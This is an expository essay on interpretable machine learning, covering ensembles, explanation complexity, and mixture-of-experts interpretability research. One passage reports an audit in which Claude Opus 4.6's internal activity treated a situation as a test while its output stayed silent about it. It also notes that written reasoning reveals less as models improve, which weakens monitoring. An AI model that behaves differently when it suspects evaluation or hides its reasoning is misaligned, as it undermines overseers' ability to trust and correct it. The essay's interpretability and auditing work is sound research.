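Choosing an interpretable model takes work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, but doesn't compare them with opaque ensembles. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, usually performed best at predicting a number. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes, and the properties of a dataset were little help in predicting which method would do best. Methods that explicitly aimed for small models took much longer to train. Rudin thinks the extra time is a smaller problem than a flawed model in a high-stakes setting.

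Her confidence comes partly from experience. When she helped predict electrical failures in New York, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Readable models let the team discuss the results with power engineers and correct the data, which improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did. In 2018, the company FICO ran a credit-scoring contest and asked for a black box with an explanation, but interpretable models predicted just as well and one won a prize.

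On tabular data, the performance gap between an opaque aggregate and an interpretable procedure is often a point or two and sometimes zero. A parole board could reasonably accept a gap that small, but a cancer screening program might not.

Rudin describes image classifiers that compare parts of a photograph with stored parts of training photographs. One classifies a bird as a clay-colored sparrow partly because its head resembles the head of a known sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from. The user can see which comparisons count, but not why the network rates two patches as similar. No short list of rules can yet replace a general-purpose language model, but a simple procedure may still be enough to combine such models, since a formula that uses only two models can nearly match a learned combiner.

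### What makes an ensemble hard to explain

Bassan and colleagues measure interpretability by how much computation an explanation requires. Besides the sufficient reasons described earlier, they study Shapley values and the smallest set of inputs whose change could reverse a decision. Shapley values divide the credit for an output among the inputs by averaging each input's contribution over every order of revealing them. In the table, "fast" means the time needed grows manageably with model size, and "hard" means no method is fast in every case, under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

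| Question about one decision | One tree | One linear model | Ensemble of either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these inputs alone fix the output? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that fixes it? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| What is the fewest inputs whose change could reverse it? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| If these inputs stay fixed, how often does the output stay the same? | Fast | Hard | Hard |
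| What is each input's Shapley value? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

Bassan and colleagues prove that ensembles stay hard to explain even if every member is below a fixed size. Reducing the number of members does help when they are trees, because a computer can then go through every combination of the trees' final branches. Three trees with twenty final branches each have 8,000 combinations, while a hundred such trees have more than 10¹³⁰. A designer who wants explainable votes should therefore prefer a few large trees to many small ones.

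Linear models behave differently because just two of them can encode a difficult puzzle. Suppose a, b, c and d are each 0 or 1. One model votes yes when 3a + 5b + 8c + 14d is at least 16, the other votes yes when it is at most 16, and the system approves a case only if both vote yes. It therefore approves only selections of the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 14 that add up to exactly 16. Here 3 + 5 + 8 is easy to find, but with hundreds of large numbers, no known method can quickly decide in every case whether such a selection exists.

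A single neural network is already hard to explain, and combining several doesn't move the problem into a harder class, because an engineer can rewrite the ensemble as one larger network.

These results concern computers, not readers. A program might quickly return a sufficient reason with 200 inputs that no loan officer could use.

### Using an ensemble without giving up the rule

One way around the difficulty is to extract rules from an ensemble and predict with those rules instead. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) describes a method that selects between 5 and 30 rules from a boosted ensemble. The selected rules consistently predicted better than compact tree models built directly from the data, and better than small trees trained to imitate an ensemble. Rudin's complaint about unfaithful explanations doesn't apply, because the rules themselves make the predictions.

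Gadzinski and Castello (2022), in *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, tried a similar idea on 4,445 short-term loans in the UK. They began with a "fast and frugal" tree, a series of questions that can end in a decision after any answer. Its five questions covered years in the current job, past defaults, savings, home ownership and whether the applicant had a fixed job. They then trained ten neural networks on the same five variables and plotted how the predicted risk of default changed with each variable and each pair of variables.

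The plots showed combinations that the tree had missed. Among applicants with five years in their job, those with no past default were half as likely to default as those with one. A fixed job made little difference unless the applicant also had savings. Gadzinski and Castello moved the question about a fixed job to the end of the tree, and in a second version added two checks based on these combinations. They tested every model on 100 random splits of the data. The last column is the simple average of the two before it.

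| Model | Correct overall (%) | Good borrowers approved (%) | Defaulters refused (%) | Average of the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tree | 72.6 | 76.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| Reordered tree | 76.6 | 92.4 | 36.4 | 64.4 |
| Reordered tree with added checks | 76.6 | 90.2 | 41.9 | 66.1 |
| Ten networks, all 13 variables | 78.8 | 89.4 | 52.5 | 71.0 |
| Logistic regression, all 13 variables | 79.1 | 91.5 | 47.0 | 69.3 |

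The new trees raise overall accuracy by four points, which Gadzinski and Castello emphasize, but they refuse far fewer of the people who go on to default. They also do worse than the original tree on the average of the two rates, which that tree was built to maximize. Since 71 percent of borrowers repaid, a lender who approved everybody would be right 71 percent of the time. The tree's form at least makes it easy to see why fewer defaulters are refused. The original had three exits that approved a loan and three that refused one, whereas the reordered tree has four that approve and two that refuse.

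Plain logistic regression had the best overall score without help from an ensemble, which supports Rudin more than it supports the combined method. Its 2.5-point lead over the new trees was not statistically significant (p = 0.204), but that p-value matches a test that treats the two scores as coming from separate groups of 889 borrowers. Both models were tested on the same borrowers, so a paired test might well have detected a difference.

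A different solution keeps the whole ensemble but changes how it averages. Suppose two networks estimate a patient's risk of disease from a scan and from whether she smokes. In both, smoking multiplies the odds of disease by 2.72, but their estimates from the scan differ. For one scan, the networks give risks of 0.12 and 0.88 if she doesn't smoke, and 0.27 and 0.95 if she does. The average risk rises from 0.50 to 0.61, so smoking multiplies the ensemble's odds by only 1.57. This effect differs from the one in either network, and it would change with the scan.

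Kook, Götschi and colleagues, in *Deep interpretable ensembles*, avoid this by averaging on the scale on which the members add up their effects. For a yes-or-no outcome, that scale is the logarithm of the odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = Σₘ wₘ log(pₘ / (1 − pₘ))

where pₘ is member m's probability and wₘ its weight. In the example, the combined risk goes from 0.50 to 0.73, and smoking again multiplies the odds by 2.72. If the members disagree about smoking, the ensemble's coefficient is simply the weighted average of theirs.

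Kook and colleagues prove that this ensemble's loss, measured by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, is never larger than its members' average loss. In tests on several public datasets, it predicted about as well as ordinary averaging. However, the method preserves only the structure its members already have. A doctor can read the effect of smoking, but the part of each network that handles the scan stays opaque.

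### Large networks without a full explanation

None of this gives people a readable version of a large language model, and the researchers best placed to produce one have turned to other work. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break networks into understandable components and describe how they interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account has proved difficult, and that the team now favors work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind.

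AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* goes further and questions whether any explanation would be short enough to understand. People can't spell out how they make their own decisions, and a description of a terabyte-sized model may be too long for anyone to grasp. This is a serious objection to Rudin's position outside tabular data, because insisting on a full explanation when none is available amounts to refusing to use the system.

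Some researchers are more hopeful. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the field misread the early evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one well-known image model were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in language models are also sparse and predictable, and that short descriptions fit them.

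testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises this work but notes that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether it applies to their unpublished architectures. Even if it does, a description of every neuron is not yet a procedure that someone can follow from input to output.

### What partial understanding can do

An engineer looking for a fault may not need a full explanation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to turn the model's internal activity into text, and another to rebuild the activity from the text alone. If the second copy succeeds, the text must carry information about the activity. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal activity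 represented the situation as a test, although its written output didn't mention one.

This training doesn't reward descriptions for being faithful, so Rudin's warning applies to them too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods. For debugging, a description that suggests where to look is already useful, and an engineer who follows a wrong lead loses only some time. But a wrong reason could lead a court to reject a valid appeal.

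Lindsey gives another reason to look inside models rather than only test them from the outside. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so their written output shows less of how they reached an answer. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

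Contesting a decision requires more exact knowledge. If clerks get 1 percent of COMPAS's inputs wrong, and the mistakes are independent, about 73 percent of forms with 130 inputs contain at least one mistake. With the three-rule list, a prisoner could check his age and record in a minute. Even a list of inputs would help a judge. COMPAS's inputs don't include the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this may assume the score already reflects it.

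People can sometimes contest an opaque decision by finding a change that would reverse it. A lender might tell an applicant that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Finding the smallest such change can be hard for an ensemble, as Bassan and colleagues show, but anyone with access to the model can verify a proposed change by running the model on the changed input. Rudin considers statements like the lender's insufficient for high-stakes decisions. A judge or lender can't learn from them how to combine the output with facts the model never received.

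Rudin worries that companies profit from a score without bearing the consequences of its mistakes. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google showed air-quality ratings from the company BreezoMeter that described the air as good, while other models rated it dangerous and people found ash on their cars. BreezoMeter's model was proprietary, so Rudin expects that the public will never learn why it rated the air as good. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require companies to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task.

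The weaker rule seems easier to enforce, since a regulator wouldn't have to decide when two models are equally accurate. It would do little for language models, which have no interpretable alternative to report. Investigators can still try to find out whether a language model's harmful action came from its training or from the instructions and context it received, and Lindsey's team increasingly does this. But the work requires access to the model's internal activity. For most commercial systems, only the developer has that access, so anyone the system harms must rely on the developer's account of what went wrong.

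## The view that an aggregate can be read through its parts

A third view is that people don't have to choose between relying on an opaque aggregate's record and replacing the aggregate with something they can read. This view applies at least to sparse aggregates, which use only a few of their members at a time. If each member does a job that people can name, the aggregate already contains readable procedures. An engineer could then look up which members handled a token and what each of them does, without having to understand every unit or train a simpler model.

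MoE models are the natural place to look for such members, because the router already divides the work among experts. A dense network has no ready-made divisions, because every unit processes every token. In Lipton's terms, the parts would have an intuitive meaning, but a person might not be able to work through the calculation. Knowing what the parts do could still be enough to find a fault. If a model keeps leaving brackets open in formulas, and one expert is known to close brackets, an engineer can start by examining that expert.

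The view fails if experts don't have jobs that people can name, and researchers have disagreed about this for years.

### An older dispute about experts

One side held that experts specialize in broad subjects such as biology or programming. Herbst and colleagues associate this view with the OLMoE and DeepSeek developers. The other side, including the Mixtral and OpenMoE developers, thought that routing depends mostly on the token itself or its grammatical role.

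Mixtral's developers compared how the router assigned text to experts across different parts of the Pile, a large text collection labeled by source, such as scientific papers, legal documents or code. They found no "obvious patterns in the assignment of experts based on the topic" and concluded that routing follows syntax more closely. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) repeated the analysis on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with about 10 million tokens from 16 sources. They divided each source's share of an expert's tokens by that source's share of all tokens. If code makes up 10 percent of all tokens but 30 percent of an expert's tokens, the ratio is 3.

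Most ratios were close to 1, although a few experts had much higher ratios for sources such as GitHub. If the model had one expert for code and another for law, a few ratios would be very high and many would be close to zero. The result is good evidence against experts for subjects as broad as the Pile's sources, but it doesn't rule out narrower specialties that occur in many kinds of text.

### Looking for one neuron per concept

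Herbst and colleagues began with the neurons inside experts. An observer should be able to tell whether a concept is present from a single neuron if the network stores each concept in its own neuron, but would need many neurons if it stores concepts in superposition. They tested six MoE models and six dense ones on 58 concepts, including adverbs, function definitions in code, tokens that contain a digit, and subscripts in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics.

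1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of which are examples of the concept.
2. In one layer of a dense model, or one expert of an MoE model, find the k neurons whose average activity differs most between examples and non-examples.
3. Train a simple classifier, called a probe, on those k neurons with three quarters of the tokens, and test it on the rest.
4. Repeat this for every layer or every expert, and keep the best result.

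The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true examples that the probe finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best single-neuron probes of MoE models often scored close to the maximum of 1. Dense models often scored badly with one neuron and caught up only as the probe used more, up to 64. The pattern held for grammar, LaTeX, code and general text. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses all 7 billion. Sparser models tended to do better. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per layer, scored higher than Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8.

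### Whether the comparison is fair

Keeping only the best result gives MoE models many more chances to get a high score. OLMoE has 64 experts in each of 16 layers, or 1,024 in all, while OLMo-7B has 32 layers. The highest of 1,024 noisy scores will usually be higher than the highest of 32, even if all the probes are equally good.

MoE scores are also noisier, because Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router sent to it. OLMoE's router sends each token to an eighth of the experts in a layer, so an average expert would receive about 625 of the 5,000 tokens. About 156 of these would be held out for testing, compared with 1,250 for a layer of the dense model. If every probe in both models had a true accuracy of 90 percent, with independent errors, the best dense probe would score about 92 percent by chance and the best OLMoE probe about 97 percent.

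Testing only on routed tokens can raise F1 in another way. The 5,000 tokens are balanced, but the router may send an expert mostly examples of the concept. If 90 percent of an expert's tokens are examples, a probe that labels every token an example has an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on the balanced tokens used for dense models. Part of a high score may therefore reflect how the router sorted the tokens rather than the neuron. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a first filter, but they describe no correction for this or for the number of experts they tried.

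The advantage of sparser models does not settle the matter either, because both effects grow with sparsity. Mixtral has 256 experts to choose from, each processing a quarter of the tokens on average, while Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144, each processing a sixteenth.

The finding could still be right. Chaudhari and colleagues trained very small networks to compress and rebuild lists of artificial concepts, then measured superposition directly from the weights, without searching for the best probe. Superposition fell when they divided the same total number of parameters among more experts. But these networks had only 20 to 100 concepts to store, so the result may not carry over to language models. A fairer probing test would choose the best expert on one set of tokens and score it on another, with the same proportion of examples for both kinds of model. Until somebody runs that test, the direction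 of Herbst and colleagues' result is more believable than its size.

### Labels for whole experts

The next experiment, which labeled whole experts, gives more direct support to the view that an aggregate can be read through its parts. Herbst and colleagues searched 2 million tokens for the passages in which each expert contributed most, measured by its weight times the size of its output. For each expert, they gave a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 20 of these passages and the words that the expert's output made more likely. The model wrote a one-sentence label, then used it to judge 20 other passages, ten in which the expert was highly active and ten taken from other experts in the same layer.

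They did this for every expert in 14 layers of three MoE models. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9. Since half the passages were positive, always answering yes would have scored 0.67.

The labels describe narrow jobs. An expert in an early layer of OLMoE handles chemical and biological word endings such as "-amine". One in layer 15 closes brackets in LaTeX, and the scorer judged all 20 passages for it correctly. Another completes terms from role-playing games; for example, it might promote "modifier" after "Strength". Qwen3 has an expert for the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that both sides in the older dispute were partly wrong, and that experts perform narrow linguistic or semantic tasks.

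To check this without labels, they sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into groups, from 10 broad ones to 5,000 narrow ones such as words about bees. They then compared the words each expert promoted with the average for its layer, on a scale from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap). In late layers, experts looked much more specialized with 5,000 groups than with 10. But finer groups tend to raise this score automatically, because merging groups hides differences between experts. The low scores with 10 groups are therefore stronger evidence that experts don't specialize in broad subjects than the high scores with 5,000 groups are that they specialize in narrow tasks.

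Herbst and colleagues also tested whether the labels could predict which expert would help produce a word. Gemini wrote 20 sentences for each of 30 experts in OLMoE, using only the expert's label. Every sentence had a trigger word, at which the expert should become active, and a target word that it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They then ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much each directly raised the target word's score.

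In most cases the labeled expert ranked first or in the top eight. The router selects only eight experts for each token and the others contribute nothing, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the expert was selected. On sentences written for other experts, the router left out the labeled expert in 80 percent of cases, but it would leave out a randomly chosen expert for 87.5 percent of tokens anyway. The contrast is still informative because the router regularly selected the expert on sentences written for it. But the test estimated each expert's direct effect without removing the expert, so it doesn't show how the output would change if the expert were missing.

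Sentences written from a label also can't reveal what else an expert does. For one expert in layer 11, 11 of the 20 example passages contained "i.e.", and Gemini decided that the expert completed abbreviations. The expert also turned "An" into "Answers" and "j" into "jungle", and it helped complete web addresses and file paths. The label didn't cover these passages, and it failed with an F1 of 0.46. Herbst and colleagues attribute this failure to a mistake by the labeling model. It could also mean that a one-sentence description of a single job is the wrong kind of description for many experts.

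### Several unrelated jobs in one expert

Lasy and colleagues hold that an aggregate can be read through its parts. A layer has far fewer experts than text has narrow topics and constructions, which they call micro-domains, so several micro-domains must share an expert. Under the domain specialization hypothesis, similar micro-domains go together, so anatomy, diseases and surgery might all go to a medical expert. Under the superposed specialization hypothesis, an expert handles a collection of unrelated micro-domains. One expert in their study responds both to instructions for a C compiler and to names of spices.

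Lasy and colleagues have two arguments for expecting the second arrangement. One extends the idea of superposition from units to whole experts, so that micro-domains can share an expert with little interference if they rarely occur together. Spices and compiler instructions, unlike diseases and surgery, almost never appear in the same text, so one expert could store both and apply whichever is relevant to the input.

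The other argument concerns load balancing. If a training batch covers only a few topics, the router can't spread its tokens evenly without splitting each topic among many experts. This argument is weaker for models trained on large batches. OLMoE's batches contained 4 million tokens, so even with documents of 4,000 tokens each, a batch would hold about 1,000 documents on many topics. The pressure to split topics would remain if developers balanced the load within smaller parts of each batch.

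The empirical test used SAE features to stand for micro-domains. To find the features that matter for an expert, Lasy and colleagues defined its margin,

m = h − τ,

where h is the router's score for the expert and τ is the score it has to beat to be among the k selected. If an expert scores 2.1 and needs more than 1.8, its margin is 0.3. Removing a feature that adds 0.5 to the margin would push the expert out. They estimated this effect for each feature and preferred features that supported the expert mainly on tokens it actually received. They let no two experts share a feature.

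A language model then described each expert's top 20 features, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single subject should have all 20 features in one cluster. If the features were unrelated, they would occupy about 16.6 clusters on average, since

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6.

The experts averaged 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE.

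These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that each expert covers one subject, but requiring an expert's features to fall in a single cluster is too strict. With 50 clusters, even a dedicated medical expert might have features in separate clusters for anatomy, drugs and hospitals. The count also weights all 20 features equally, so an expert with one very important feature and 19 minor ones could look as varied as an expert with 20 equally important ones. The experts' features were still more closely related than random ones, which Lasy and colleagues take as a sign of some thematic coherence.

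Further evidence comes from classifiers trained to predict routing from the features active on each token. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, classifiers had an F1 of 0.28 when they could use only the strongest feature and 0.79 when they could use 128. Routing depends on many features at once, although many related features could produce the same pattern.

### Descriptions that list several jobs

If an expert serves several functions, a description has to cover them all. Lasy and colleagues' method, RouterInterp, collects two sets of passages for each of an expert's 45 most important features. The feature is active in both sets, but the router selects the expert in only one. A language model compares the sets and writes a single description of the expert that merges similar patterns and keeps different ones separate. For an expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the description listed injuries such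 as bruises and blisters, punctuation in code and formulas, the last parts of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

A second language model then used the description to predict which passages contained tokens sent to the expert. The table gives the average F1 for this task.

| Source of the description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 tokens most often sent to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
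| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The improvement is large, but in one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, precision was only 0.47, so when the model predicted from a description that an expert had been active, it was wrong slightly more often than right. The descriptions also get long. Going from 25 features to 45 added about 90 tokens to the average description but only about 0.03 to its score.

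The language model judge doesn't seem to be the main weakness. In a check on 150 examples, it agreed with people about 86 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other about 81 percent of the time.

### Strongest effects and ordinary traffic

Herbst and colleagues report scores above 0.8 for most experts. Lasy and colleagues got only 0.31 on OLMoE with the same method, but the two tests had different requirements.

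| | Herbst and colleagues | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Passages with the expert active | 10, all among its largest contributions | 15, containing any token sent to it |
| Other passages | 10 | 85 |
| F1 from always answering yes | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| What counted as a match | A rough fit to the label | A specific fit in context |

The mix of passages alone accounts for much of the difference. RouterInterp had a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64, which implies false alarms on about 13 percent of the passages without the expert. With ten passages of each kind, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give an F1 of about 0.72. This conversion is rough because the figures are averages over experts.

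The choice of positive passages matters more for what the scores mean. Herbst and colleagues searched 62,500 passages and selected the 40 in which the expert contributed most. They drew from these 40 both the passages for writing a label and the positive passages for testing it, so a label can fit them perfectly and still miss nearly everything else the expert does. When Lasy and colleagues tested such labels on OLMoE's ordinary traffic, 19 percent were so narrow that they scored zero.

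Herbst and colleagues' figures for the LaTeX expert show the same contrast. With 5,000 word groups, the words it promotes are quite specialized, with a score of 0.349, but the tokens it receives score only 0.065, close to an average mix for the layer. The expert can therefore look like a specialist or a generalist, depending on whether an observer measures the words it promotes or the tokens it receives.

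The measurements in the two papers are compatible because one set describes an expert's strongest effects and the other describes all the tokens routed to it. But the conclusions conflict if "experts perform narrow tasks" means that each expert performs only one. Herbst and colleagues haven't shown that, and the evidence from RouterInterp makes it unlikely for most experts in the layers studied.

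The disagreement may also be partly about what counts as one job. An expert that closes brackets will do so in papers on physics, statistics and economics, so a method that sorts features by meaning could count several jobs where there is only one operation. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether the micro-domains in an expert need similar processing. If they do, that could explain some of the variety they found, but it is hard to see what operation spices and compiler instructions have in common.

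Herbst and colleagues could reply that an expert's strongest effects matter most, since it may change very little on its other tokens. That depends on how the contributions add up. Suppose an expert makes a contribution of size 10 on the 1 percent of its tokens that belong to the labeled task, and 0.5 on the others. The labeled task then accounts for about 17 percent of the total. If the small contributions were 0.01, it would account for 91 percent. Neither paper reports this share, which would be a better measure of a label's value than its F1 is.

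For an engineer, the difference matters most when she wants to change something. A label based on an expert's strongest effects can help her find the expert behind an unexpected bracket, but she can't use it to predict what else will break if she removes that expert. Herbst and colleagues warn that a short label can hide these other effects, and recommend treating labels as tentative and checking them by removing experts.

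### Following a token through several layers

The path a token takes through several layers may be a better part to read than a single expert. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, agree that individual experts respond to unrelated things, but argue that each path has a single meaning. They followed 500 colons through Qwen3-30B-A3B, recording the highest-scoring expert in each layer. Colons that introduced a type in Python code, colons that introduced a clause and colons in times of day took visibly different paths.

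In one experiment on gpt-oss-20b, about 10 million tokens in English, Chinese and Spanish were grouped by their paths through the experts in nine middle layers. Tokens with identical paths often had related meanings, even across languages. One group contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and "grasa", the Spanish word for fat. This fits well with superposed specialization. If an expert handles both spices and compiler instructions, we learn little about a token from its being sent there. But the next layer's expert may handle only one of the two, and each further layer narrows the possibilities.

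The difficulty is the number of paths. With 32 experts per layer, there are 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, possible paths through nine layers. Most will never occur, but an engineer can't list the paths as she can list 32 experts. Looking at other tokens that took the same path as the one she is investigating may still be enough to explain a particular mistake.

### Models designed for readable experts

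If ordinary experts are only partly readable, developers could design more readable ones. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) describe a model called MoE-X in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*. They had found that small language models became easier to interpret when their layers had more neurons and fewer of them were active at once. An MoE layer already has many neurons, most of them in experts that are switched off, but nearly all the neurons in the active experts respond to every token.

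MoE-X changes this in two ways. Its experts set negative values to zero, which reduced the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166 in one test. Its router favors the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. It estimates this from the average and spread of each expert's weights, so it doesn't have to run them all.

Yang and colleagues first trained models on records of chess games, because the board has known properties that a neuron might represent. They used two measures. Coverage is the F1 score of the neuron that best predicts each board property, averaged over all the properties. Reconstruction is how well an observer could rebuild the position from the neurons. All the models used about the same number of parameters for each token.

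| Model | Prediction loss (lower is better) | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet, better version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Standard MoE | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The design did not reduce accuracy here, and chess positions could be reconstructed much more reliably from the readable model. Most of that gain came from setting negative values to zero, since the new router raised reconstruction only from 0.829 to 0.840. Coverage was barely higher than in the standard MoE model. Both MoE models also had four times as many neurons as the dense one, so the search for the best neuron again had more candidates.

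Monet's result is surprising because its developers gave it a very large number of small experts so that each would have a single meaning. Lasy and colleagues report that the developers found routing easier to interpret as the number of experts grew. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet did badly because its method of choosing experts links their scores, which stops them from working independently. However, the comparison comes from the makers of a competing design and covers only chess.

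MoE-X predicted ordinary text as well as a standard MoE model or slightly worse. Yang and colleagues trained two sizes of each model and measured perplexity on four collections of text. The standard model did better in five of the eight comparisons and MoE-X in three. On web text, the smaller MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.42, against 18.36 for the standard model, but the larger one did better, with 14.78 against 15.43. A language model could describe the smaller MoE-X's neurons about as accurately as the SAE features of a dense model, and the larger one's somewhat more accurately. However, replacing the dense model's original activity with the SAE's reconstruction raised its perplexity on web text from 22.83 to 31.60.

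A more recent design requires much more computation. A standard MoE layer adds its experts' outputs together, so several experts change the same numbers even if each has a clear function. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) prevent this by giving each expert its own coordinate, which is one of the numbers in the layer's output. Each layer has 768 experts and 768 coordinates, and the router selects 38 experts for each token. Each selected expert receives the token's whole internal representation but can change only its own coordinate.

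An experiment with artificial data shows why this might matter. One of 32 hidden causes generated each example, and the models had to infer it to make good predictions. Knowing which experts a model used revealed about as much about the cause in the standard mixture-of-experts (MoE) model as in the new design. But the new design kept this information separate in the output, while the sum in the standard model mixed it together again.

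Mankash and colleagues then trained language models on 10 billion tokens of science and code. To measure readability, a language model described each coordinate from passages in which it was highly active, and scored how well the description fitted new passages. Vague descriptions fit almost anything, so they also scored descriptions borrowed from other coordinates. If r is the score of the right description and q the score of the borrowed one, the specificity is

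(r − q) / (1 − q).

| Model | Loss on new text (lower is better) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Standard MoE | 2.220 | 0.268 |
| One coordinate per expert | 2.417 | 0.523 |

The new design was more readable than the dense model and predicted slightly better. Its coordinates were about as readable as the features of an SAE trained on the dense model, which scored 0.489. However, its loss was 0.197 higher than the standard MoE model's, which means about 22 percent higher perplexity. The standard model had a third more parameters and used 3.3 percent more computation per token, so the design may not explain the whole gap.

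The standard MoE model had the best predictions and the least readable output. Mankash and colleagues found that its coordinates were no more specific than random mixtures of them. This shows that sparse routing alone doesn't make every part of a model readable. It doesn't contradict Herbst and colleagues, who examined neurons inside the experts, before the layer adds up the experts' outputs.

Chaudhari and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their small networks. The dense ones stored more concepts by using superposition, and their loss was lower by about 0.03 to 0.08. The gap became small as the number of experts increased. Together with the MoE-X results, this suggests that making a model readable doesn't always reduce its performance much. But all of these models are tiny by current standards, and a hospital might accept a performance drop of a few percent that would put off a company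 competing for the best model.

Readable coordinates make some tasks easier. Mankash and colleagues traced how their model completed "A right angle is 90" with "degrees". They found four coordinates in different layers, with labels about numbers and measurements, that supported one another and the final word. Zeroing all four had a far larger effect than zeroing almost any other four from the same layers, but it lowered the probability of "degrees" only from 0.715 to 0.670. The model had other ways to reach the answer, which an engineer would still have to find after reading all four labels.

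## How ensembles lose diversity in training

Training often leaves the members of an ensemble too similar to check one another well. Because each member is a complete model that gives its own answer, an ensemble looks easier to judge than a set of experts inside one network, and a user may count agreement among fifteen members as fifteen pieces of evidence when it is worth fewer.

### What averaging gains

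Suppose the true value is y, and m members make predictions q₁ to qₘ with mean q̄. Each member's error has two parts, its distance from the mean and the mean's distance from the truth:

qᵢ − y = (qᵢ − q̄) + (q̄ − y).

Squaring both sides gives

(qᵢ − y)² = (qᵢ − q̄)² + 2(qᵢ − q̄)(q̄ − y) + (q̄ − y)².

Now take the average over all members. The middle term disappears, because distances from a mean always add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

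(q̄ − y)² = (1/m) Σ (qᵢ − y)² − (1/m) Σ (qᵢ − q̄)².

An ensemble's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus their average squared distance from the mean prediction. Krogh and Vedelsby published this result, the ambiguity decomposition, in 1994. If the truth is 10 and three members predict 8, 11 and 14, their mean is 11. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. Their squared distances from the mean are 9, 0 and 9, which average 6. The ensemble's squared error is 7 − 6 = 1.

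Changing a prediction usually changes both terms on the right, so the equation can't show that adding spread lowers error. If the members predict 5, 11 and 17, the spread rises from 6 to 24 and the average error from 7 to 25, so the ensemble's error is still 1. If instead only the highest prediction changes, from 14 to 20, the spread rises to 26 and the average error to 35, so the ensemble's error rises to 9.

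### Bias, variance and diversity

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extend the decomposition to many other measures of error. They consider what would happen on average if engineers repeated the whole training process with many different training sets:

expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity.

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make. A member's bias is the gap between that model's prediction and the member's typical prediction across training runs. Its variance is how far its predictions from individual runs scatter around that typical prediction. Diversity is the expected spread among the members' predictions.

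How members are combined has to match the measure of error. Squared error requires the plain mean. Log loss requires averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the same as averaging log odds. No such formula exists for majority votes scored only as right or wrong. Wood and colleagues prove that for these votes, the effect of disagreement depends on the correct answers. For example, independent voters who are usually wrong do worse by majority vote than they would if they all voted alike.

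Diversity lowers the expected loss only if bias and variance stay the same. They do when a designer adds more trees of the same kind, and in an experiment on house prices, the whole improvement from adding trees came from diversity. But bias and variance can change when the designer changes the members themselves. On handwritten digits, networks with 20 hidden units made more diverse ensembles than networks with 100, but the larger networks had so much less bias and variance that their ensembles predicted better.

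The theory also implies that an ensemble of identically designed models has the same bias as one member, so averaging removes only errors that vary between training runs. Combining different kinds of models can also reduce bias.

### Separate networks that act like one

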